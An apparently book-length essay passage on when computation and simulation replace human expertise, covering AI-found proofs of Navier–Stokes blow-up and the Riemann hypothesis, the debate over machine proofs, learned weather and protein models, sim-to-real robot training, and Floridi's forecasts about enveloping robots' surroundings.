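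Unlike a move in chess, a command in a proof can split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. Induction, for example, requires one proof for the starting case and another for the step from each number to the next. AlphaProof therefore scores such a goal by its hardest part, because the whole proof fails if that part can't be proved.

AlphaProof learned from its own successes, but people had written too few problems in Lean for it to practise on. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and Lean could check its attempts.

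For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. A language model generates many variations on the problem, some of them simpler, and AlphaProof trains on these before returning to the original. With this method it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. People had first translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each one that needed the extra training, while contestants had nine hours for all six. Scientific American notes that DeepMind announced these results more than a year before it published the methods.

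### OpenAI's attack on the Navier–Stokes problem

By September 2026, AI systems could work on much harder problems in ordinary mathematical language and translate into Lean only at the end. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to forecast weather and design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Under the official wording, a solution can be either a proof that flows stay smooth or an example of one that doesn't, and the example may include a smooth outside force.

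OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found such an example. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of the model as agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. The agents proved that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

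OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, though that time seems to include at least part of the Euler work. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

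OpenAI's researchers made several important decisions along the way:

- They chose the problems, and added easier ones such as the Euler question.
- They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a blow-up.
- After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the others.
- They gave those agents the Euler solution.
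- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas and share them between groups.
- They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became ready.

The successful group had received ideas from others in this way. So computation replaced most of the human work of constructing the proof, while people made some of the choices a senior researcher would make, such as which problem looked ready to be solved.

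OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not said what the internal model costs to run, and neither figure includes the cost of training it.

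### Two mathematicians with AI

OpenAI started its effort because of rumours about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. The two had been using AI in a private collaboration. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blow-up for three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. According to Understanding AI, Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month.

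Alpöge and Buckmaster built on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that their method starts with a known flow and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples. The larger motion makes each ripple grow exponentially until it dominates the flow, and then the next ripple is added. Alpöge and Buckmaster replaced the rough outside force that earlier versions needed with a smooth one.

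OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up his approach after hearing of his progress. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck says that the company's Euler proof works quite differently and that nobody used the two mathematicians' prompts or proofs. However, OpenAI said in its announcement that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Whichever account is right, an important idea behind the proof came from people, either through the mathematical literature or more directly.

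In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up without any outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a proof of the unforced Euler result. Tao (2026) explains their strategy for Navier–Stokes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They computed an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. According to Hindustan Times, when the paper appeared, its public files did not yet include a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

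| Blow-up result | Date (2026) | Who produced it | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth force | September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | No figure |
| Euler, no force | September | OpenAI's agents | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force | September | OpenAI's agents | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion tokens |
| Euler, no force | November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | No figure |
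| Navier–Stokes, no force | November | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | No figure |

Two experts in the field therefore nearly matched a team with thousands of agents and later surpassed its result. This suggests that expertise can replace some of the computation, but nobody can say how much without figures for the experts' AI use.

### More agents or a better model?

OpenAI changed the number of agents and the model at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The formula for repeated sampling shows how the two interact. If each of 10,000 independent agents has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 1%. If a better model raises each agent's chance to one in 10,000, the group's chance rises to 63%. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so the formula does not describe them exactly, but it shows why the same number of agents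 may fail with one model and succeed with a better one.

The Euler result is the best evidence that the model mattered. Fewer than 100 agents solved a famous problem in about two days, so a huge number of agents was not always necessary. OpenAI also says it made the attempt partly because its internal model had suddenly improved. But it doesn't report solving Navier–Stokes with only 100 agents, and the full group could build on the Euler solution.

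Separating these effects would require more runs, for example with GPT-6 Astra instead of the new model, or with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the new model. OpenAI has published no such runs. One success also isn't enough to estimate a success rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a second run would have needed 50 hours or 500. The other Millennium problems can't serve as a comparison because OpenAI moved agents away from them partway through.

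OpenAI's account also leaves out how the agents recognised a promising idea before they had a complete proof. AlphaProof gets feedback from Lean after every command. In OpenAI's run, Lean provided the final check, and the agents presumably had to judge most of the 130 billion tokens themselves.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, but that the attempt had produced a partial result about the zeros. OpenAI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers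 a generalised version for related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of the work. Alpöge had seen two ideas work well together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument is based on one that Stepanov used for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument counts repeated zeros, which mathematicians can find by differentiating a polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude replaced differentiation with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, using about √X of them for a calculation over primes up to X.

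There seems to be no published figure for how much computation this took, whether in agents, tokens or cost. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Anthropic declined to comment for *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, published by Hindustan Times. Several news outlets repeated Alpöge's remark that the work had produced 250,000 pages, but he later apologised and said it was a joke, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

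The length of the proof is a poor guide to how much computation the search used. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written. At ten tokens a line, that would be about 170 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. But a search can discard far more text than it keeps, and this one may have used much less or much more computation than OpenAI's.

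Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and its formal statement. Volunteers had used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's existing version of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes and another about three.

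### Does solving a problem mean understanding it?

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted that the Riemann proof was very probably right but told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand it (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Mathematicians have to follow the reasoning to check an ordinary paper, so they should learn why the theorem is true, but Lean lets them know that it is true without knowing why.

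Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned about this in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could find one without them. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. They fear that if companies use famous problems as benchmarks, solutions will arrive faster than anyone can explain them or give proper credit, and that the process that trains mathematicians and produces new questions may suffer.

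Their worry resembles a problem with reward models, where choosing answers by an imperfect score eventually favours the ones it overrates. The number of solved problems was a good measure of understanding while people had to understand a problem to solve it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper runs to 166 pages but contains little of the usual explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares such a result to flying to the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

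Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes some mathematicians as solving problems in order to understand and others as seeking understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers doesn't think either approach is wrong. His research group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without those insights, and Gowers says the group has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson. He still considers the study of human reasoning worthwhile for its own sake.

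*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two further replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they do not fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb. He adds that if machines with enough computation can solve celebrated problems, mathematicians learn something about how hard those problems were. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but objects that universities and journals spent decades rewarding mathematicians for how many results they published.

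Nguyen's argument is a good defence of using machine-made proofs, but it doesn't address what students lose if they no longer learn by working on open problems. His claim about computation also goes further than the evidence, since the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs also drew on human ideas and direction. The medallists don't deny that AI can solve major problems. They object that computation now produces proofs without the explanations that used to come with them, so those have to be produced separately.

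Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians who studied OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis worked quite differently. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a draft guide to its methods within two days, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon.

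## When can simulation replace experience?

AlphaProof could learn from its own attempts at proofs because Lean checked them. Practice like this replaces experience that people build up over years, and a program can generate as much of it as its developers can pay for. Outside games and formal proofs, the approach works only if people can write down how the world responds to an action and have enough computing power to calculate the response. They can do this fairly well for the weather, less well for a hand turning a puzzle cube, and not at all for many diseases.

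### Turning a process into a game

The other half of Floridi's 2019 article is about where AI gets its data. He uses "historical data" for records of things that happened, such as brain scans or the moves of a grandmaster's game. A machine produces synthetic data without outside examples, as AlphaZero does when it plays against itself. Hybrid data lie in between, as when a network learns from photographs and then generates faces of people who do not exist.

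Whether simulation can replace experience depends on whether the activity has constitutive rules, as chess does. A program given only the laws of football could not produce a realistic pass, because the laws don't describe how a ball skids on wet grass or how quickly a defender turns. Football clubs can still use AI to study opponents or find players, but they need records of real matches to do so.

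Floridi calls turning a process into a game "ludifying". It requires first describing the process as a game with a goal, then finding constitutive rules for it. He predicts that if both steps succeed, AI will produce all its own data and become the best player on the planet.

Floridi uses brain tumours as an example of a process for which simulation cannot replace real data. Researchers have general principles about how tumours develop, but nobody knows the exact rules, and Floridi thinks that may never change. Without these constitutive rules, a program cannot generate tumours that are as informative as those of real patients. AI must instead learn from records people have collected, such as scans, but it may still outperform experts. Floridi cites a system for detecting eye disease, built by DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which matched or exceeded specialists' referral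 decisions after training on only 14,884 scans.

Floridi allows for degrees between chess and tumours, and much of science and engineering falls between the two. Nobody invented the rules of the atmosphere, but physicists know them well enough to compute a great deal from them. Exact rules also don't guarantee useful practice. KataGo trained under the exact rules of Go and still lost to the ring trap.

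### Richardson's six-hour forecast

Early weather forecasters plotted observations on a map and judged from experience how the pattern would develop. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate it instead. He divided the atmosphere over part of Europe into cells, treated conditions within each cell as uniform, and used the equations of fluid motion and heat to work out how fast the pressure and wind were changing.

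Richardson (1922) writes in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* that drawing up the forms and doing the first calculation took him "the best part of six weeks". The resulting forecast covered six hours. According to *American Scientist*, it predicted that the air pressure at a point in Bavaria would rise by an impossible 145 millibars, but the actual pressure hardly changed.

The Met Office's *Celebrating 100 years of scientific forecasting* says that Richardson's method was right and that the error came from his data. Fast pressure waves are always crossing the atmosphere, with little effect on the weather. In Richardson's equations, small mismatches between the starting winds and pressures had the same effect as enormous waves of this kind. He then assumed that the rate of change at one moment would hold for six hours, which treated a brief fluctuation as a lasting trend. Meteorologists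 later repeated the calculation with balanced starting data and got a realistic change.

The method was also far too slow. Calculating six hours of weather took six weeks, 168 times as long as the weather itself. Richardson thought a practised person might work ten times faster, and estimated that 32 people could just keep pace with the weather at two points on the map.

Electronic computers removed that obstacle. Researchers made the first computer forecasts on ENIAC in 1950, and the useful range of forecasts has since grown by about a day per decade, according to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), so a five-day forecast in 2022 was as good as a one-day forecast in 1982. Computers took over most of the work of judging how a weather map would develop, but forecasters still chose between models and corrected for the models' known biases.

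Progress was slow because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means small errors grow. Suppose an error in the starting data doubles every two days. Halving that error extends the useful range of the forecast by only two days, and extending it by ten days requires starting data 32 times as accurate. Weather services therefore restart their models several times a day from fresh observations. They also run each model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If the results differ widely, the forecast is uncertain.

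### Forecasts without the equations

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, without solving the physical equations. To look further ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms.

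Google DeepMind tested its AI model on tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's path and strength were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that usually takes about a decade. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, who found that DeepMind's model beat all other computer models on path and strength over the whole Atlantic season.

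DeepMind's model also did well in 2026. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October, conventional models at first predicted it would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that, a week before Isaias formed, the model had indicated that a cyclone could develop. One storm is limited evidence, and the center's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, puts more weight on results over a season.

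The learned model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, whereas the leading physics models take hours on a supercomputer. An expert quoted in WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’* (2025) says that traditional models use 10,000 to 100,000 times more time and energy. DeepMind can therefore run 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, up from 50 in 2025, which makes it easier to find rare but dangerous outcomes such as sudden strengthening.

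Developers first have to train the learned model. Suppose training takes as much computation as 100,000 forecasts with a physics model, and each forecast from the learned model takes almost none. If a weather service runs 1,000 scenarios four times a day, the learned model replaces 4,000 physics forecasts daily, and after 25 days it has saved as much computation as its training used. No weather service would have run that many physics forecasts, so in practice the benefit is partly less computation and partly a better picture of the risks.

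That calculation leaves out the computation behind the training data. Instruments cover only part of the atmosphere, so researchers fill the gaps by running a physics model over past observations, which produces what Floridi calls hybrid data. Dan Brown, operations chief at the National Hurricane Center, told AFP that physics-based models had built the baseline the AI models learned from. Learned weather models rely on earlier simulation just as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network relied on Stockfish's search.

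Errors in the data can carry over into the model. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, points out that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, where hurricanes undergo much of their development, and that the simulations used to fill the gap contain approximations. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, note that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength. DeepMind's model predicted strength better, perhaps because it also learned from expert-compiled storm records.

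Researchers do not fully understand why DeepMind's model does so well. It uses data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models, and researchers had assumed that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail. Brown says that individual models' forecasts can change wildly from one run to the next, so his specialists still decide which models to trust for a given storm and blend the best of them.

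### Why AlphaFold did not simulate folding

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms, so in principle a computer can start with an unfolded chain and calculate how it folds. But the calculation takes many steps, because atoms vibrate so fast that the simulation can advance only about two millionths of a billionth of a second at a time. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second therefore takes about 500 billion steps, and each step requires calculating the forces on thousands of atoms in the protein and the surrounding water.

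In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve proteins on Anton, a supercomputer built for such simulations. The proteins had at most 80 amino acids and folded unusually fast. A typical human protein has several hundred amino acids and may take far longer to fold.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved most of the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020 without simulating how proteins fold. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It also compared each protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably close. In that year's CASP, a contest in which teams predict newly measured structures before they are published, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out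 of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

Training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. As with the weather, each prediction took much less computation, but the model needed data that laboratories had spent decades collecting. DeepMind also used some synthetic data. An early version of the model, trained on measured structures, predicted about 350,000 more, and DeepMind trained again on the predictions with the highest confidence scores.

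AlphaFold could predict a protein's shape without simulating how it folds because most proteins each reach one shape regardless of the route they take. Its predictions provide much less information about that route, and they are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives or no fixed shape. Learning how a protein moves still requires simulation or experiments.

### A robot hand with 13,000 years of practice

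A Rubik's cube is defined by exact rules, and ordinary software can find a solution from any position. But turning the faces with five robot fingers depends on friction, slipping and slightly elastic plastic, which no simulator reproduces exactly. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used existing software to find the solution and trained OpenAI's robot hand entirely in simulation to carry it out.

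Trials on the real robot hand were slow and wore it out, but simulated trials could run in parallel on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Over several months, the control program accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Because the simulation was inaccurate, Akkaya and colleagues varied it. They began with settings measured on the real hand and widened the range of a setting whenever the program performed well at the limits of that range. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the width of the cube from 49 to 66 millimetres. A program that can handle all these simulated conditions has a better chance of handling the real ones. Its network also had a memory, which let it adjust to a particular cube during a trial. In simulation, turning the whole cube to bring up a new face took about 1.6 seconds longer the first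 time than it did later, and erasing the memory partway through a trial slowed the program down again.

They measured the benefit on a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| How the simulation varied | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
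|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically widened, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically widened, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The programs in the first two rows scored almost the same in simulation, but one did five times as well on the real hand. A simulator can therefore give false positives, as incomplete software tests do. An image model trained without variation had the same problem, misjudging the cube's orientation by only 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees in reality. A model trained with variation was off by about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 in reality.

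On the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials of a 43-step sequence, equivalent to solving a very thoroughly scrambled cube. The best program completed at least half the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. If every step had the same chance of success, a 20% rate over 43 steps would mean about 96% per step. With only two successes in ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The cube contained sensors that reported the position of its faces, and when the program had to rely on cameras alone, it never completed the sequence.

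### Simulated training since 2025

Simulation has since become a standard way to train robots that walk or fly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists successes that include robust walking over difficult ground and racing drones that beat human champions. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports widespread industrial use of simulation for four-legged and humanoid robots, but notes that moving an object around within the hand is still a challenge.

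Much of the difference comes from contact, since a drone in flight touches nothing while a hand may touch an object in many places at once. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that materials deform under pressure, that friction changes with speed, and that surfaces can stick, slip or separate. Simulators approximate these effects with simpler formulas to save computation. A program can learn to exploit the resulting errors, for example by using a grip that holds only because the simulated friction is wrong.

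Recent results vary widely with the method. *DexSim2Real* (2026) used a large pretrained model to adjust the variations in the simulator. Its robot succeeded at picking up and placing objects 97% of the time in simulation and 92% in reality. For manipulating an object within the hand, the rates were 81% and 71%, compared with 65% and 32% for a program trained with conventional random variation. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) starts from a single video of a person doing the task, then trains in simulation. It reports 95.7% success in the real world over seven tasks. Reinforcement learning without the video succeeded in 16 of 35 trials when it controlled only the fingers.

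Adding real experience to simulated training often helps. In *DEXTERA* (2026), three types of program trained only on simulated data succeeded in 16% to 37% of real trials. When they were also trained on a limited number of real demonstrations, they succeeded in 56% to 68%.

Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, finds that simulation remains the main way to teach robots to turn objects in the hand, because people can hardly demonstrate these movements by operating a robot. But simulated touch is still weak, and many developers now record people's hands with cameras and gloves. One company reported that 10,000 hours of glove recordings were more useful than two million hours of web video. Other developers train networks on video to predict what will happen next, and let robots practise on those predictions. Like the learned weather models, these networks learn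 from records of the real world instead of relying on hand-written physics.

### Conditions for replacing experience

Simulation can replace experience only when people know the rules well enough and have enough computing power to work out their consequences. Errors must not grow faster than the system can correct them. The goal must also be measurable, or the program cannot learn from its simulated attempts.

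| Task | Rules | Cost of simulation | Errors | Data from the real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Exact | Affordable | None in the rules | None needed |
| Forecasting weather | Good approximation | Affordable | Stay manageable for days | Constant observations |
| Predicting protein shapes | Good approximation | Too high for most proteins | Depend on approximations of the forces | Measured structures |
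| Walking robots | Fair approximation | Affordable | Usually correctable | Measurements of the robot |
| Robot hands | Poor for contact and touch | Affordable | Often end in a dropped object | Demonstrations and recordings |
| Brain tumours | Largely unknown | No adequate simulation | Unknown | Scans and patient records |

A simple model shows why correction matters so much. Suppose an error grows by a factor g between corrections, each correction removes a share c of it, and inaccuracies in the simulator then add a new error d. An error of size e becomes

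g(1 − c)e + d

If g(1 − c) is below 1, the error settles at d / (1 − g(1 − c)). For example, if the error grows by half between corrections (g = 1.5), each correction removes half of it (c = 0.5), and d = 1 millimetre, it settles at 4 millimetres. If each correction removes only a fifth (c = 0.2), g(1 − c) is 1.2 and the error grows without limit. Walking robots can measure their tilt and adjust many times a second, so a mediocre simulator is good enough for them. A robot hand often hides the object from its own cameras, and no correction helps once it has dropped the object. A forecast for next week cannot use next week's observations, so even an excellent weather model can only predict a limited time ahead.

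The goal can be harder to specify than it looks. Researchers can check a forecast against the actual weather and a predicted protein structure against a measured one, but for many physical tasks a simulator can only check whether the robot completed a procedure. Pei describes a simulated test in which robots weigh powder for a chemistry experiment. A robot could finish the weighing and still produce a measurement that was useless for the experiment.

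## Do physical skills yield to redesigned environments?

People can arrange a robot's surroundings so that its task takes less skill, which Floridi calls enveloping. For example, a robot that drops unfamiliar objects may do well if it handles only familiar ones. Floridi's 2019 article contains forecasts about laundry, cars, shoes and sport that are specific enough to check. Since then, robots have begun to learn physical skills from large collections of recorded movements, which may reduce the need to rearrange their surroundings.

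### Fitting the world to the machine

Floridi took the term "envelope" from industrial robotics, where it means the space within which a robot can work successfully. In his dishwasher example, racks hold the plates still and the machine sprays every surface, so it never has to grip a wet plate or find the dirt.

Amazon applies the same idea to a whole building when it lays out a warehouse to suit the robots that move its shelves. For vehicles, Floridi compares an airport shuttle with the school bus in his village. A driverless shuttle is plausible because airports are highly controlled. The school bus driver has to cope with snow and country lanes with no signals or satellite coverage, and Floridi thinks it very unlikely that anyone could envelop that route.

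People can also redesign the product. In 2016 Nike released the HyperAdapt 1.0, a shoe with a sensor, a motor and cables that adjust its fit. The wearer has nothing to tie, so no one has to build a robot that can tie a bow.

### Moravec's paradox

Enveloping is useful because many tasks that people find easy are very hard for machines. Computers beat the best human chess players while still relying on people to move the pieces. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s.

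*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the usual evolutionary explanation of the paradox. Human brains evolved to be very good at handling objects because our ancestors did it every day, whereas they rarely needed calculus. We are not conscious of how we handle objects, which makes it hard to write a program that does the same. Even an expert violinist's instructions are only a starting point for a student, who still has to practise.

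The company also attributes machines' difficulty with physical tasks to a lack of data. Language models learn from text on the web, but nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. If this lack of data is the main reason physical tasks are hard for machines, then enough recordings of physical behaviour should make the tasks easier without any change to the surroundings.

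### Floridi's forecasts

Floridi made four claims that can be compared with later evidence:

- Box-like machines, rather than human-shaped robots, will do the laundry.
- Driverless cars will become a commodity once people can envelop their surroundings.
- Lacing and tying shoes are tasks that resist machines.
- A team of androids that wins the football World Cup is science fiction.

He set no dates, so a forecast that has not come true by 2026 may still come true. Three of the four forecasts are also about what machines cannot do yet, and steady progress in robotics would eventually overturn them even if enveloping remained useful.

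### Which robots have left the laboratory?

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI, judging each by the robot that did it best. They counted only robots that sense their surroundings and decide what to do without human control. This leaves out most industrial robots, including some of the clearest examples of enveloping, such as arms that weld the same joint on thousands of cars.

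| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting pipes and cables underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food, transporting a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Major limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
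| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

Warehouse picking fits Floridi's forecast well. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, handles anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. But it is fixed in place, works in an area without people and signals for help when it cannot handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes, works alone only after an employee has brought it to the right container. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots are more than 99% reliable in warehouses, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that picks 300 items an hour would fail about three times an hour at 99% and about once every three hours at 99.9%. A warehouse can keep someone nearby to deal with these failures.

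Underwater inspection fits the forecast less well. Hydrus, a small robotic submarine, works at depths of up to 300 metres, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars. Nobody redesigned either environment for the robot. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The commercial successes all seem to involve tasks where small errors do little harm. Enveloping is one way to achieve this, but some environments already tolerate small errors.

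Homes leave little room for error, and they keep changing. People buy new pans and move the furniture, and few would want to retrain a robot each time. Rivière and Denain therefore consider transfer, the ability to handle objects and places absent from the training data, the main obstacle to wider use. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of AI.

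### Why the laundry boxes failed

The human-shaped robot Floridi had in mind was TEO, built at Carlos III University of Madrid. It was 1.8 metres tall and could iron a shirt if somebody first put it on the ironing board. He doubted that such robots were the future and expected more from two box-like machines, FoldiMate for folding clothes and Effie for ironing them.

Neither machine succeeded. FoldiMate's makers planned to sell it for $980 from the end of 2019, but the company reportedly closed in 2021. The consumer organisation Which? had warned that having to feed in every garment might be as frustrating as folding by hand. Effie pressed up to 12 garments at once on special hangers, and its makers hoped to launch it in late 2019, according to Digital Trends' *Evolving Effie ironing machine will soon get wrinkles out of pants, too*. That August, the gadget site Homecrux reported that Effie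 had been through more than 40 prototypes and was still changing. It does not appear to have gone on general sale.

A Japanese machine called Laundroid was supposed to sort and fold a whole pile of clothes. Its maker went bankrupt in April 2019, a month after Floridi's article appeared, with debts that Gizmodo put at a little over $20 million. Engadget (2019) reports that a version shown in 2018 struggled with basic T-shirts unless they came from a carefully prepared basket.

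Putting a shirt into one of these boxes took much of the skill the box was supposed to replace. Loading a plate into a dishwasher is much quicker than washing it, but clipping a shirt into a folding machine saves little time. If folding a shirt by hand takes 15 seconds and clipping it in takes 10, a load of 30 shirts saves two and a half minutes, which hardly justifies spending $980. The failure of these products shows that moving a task into a machine helps only if the machine is easy to load. It does not refute Floridi's general argument, because he had allowed that such machines might be expensive or unreliable and might take a form nobody had imagined.

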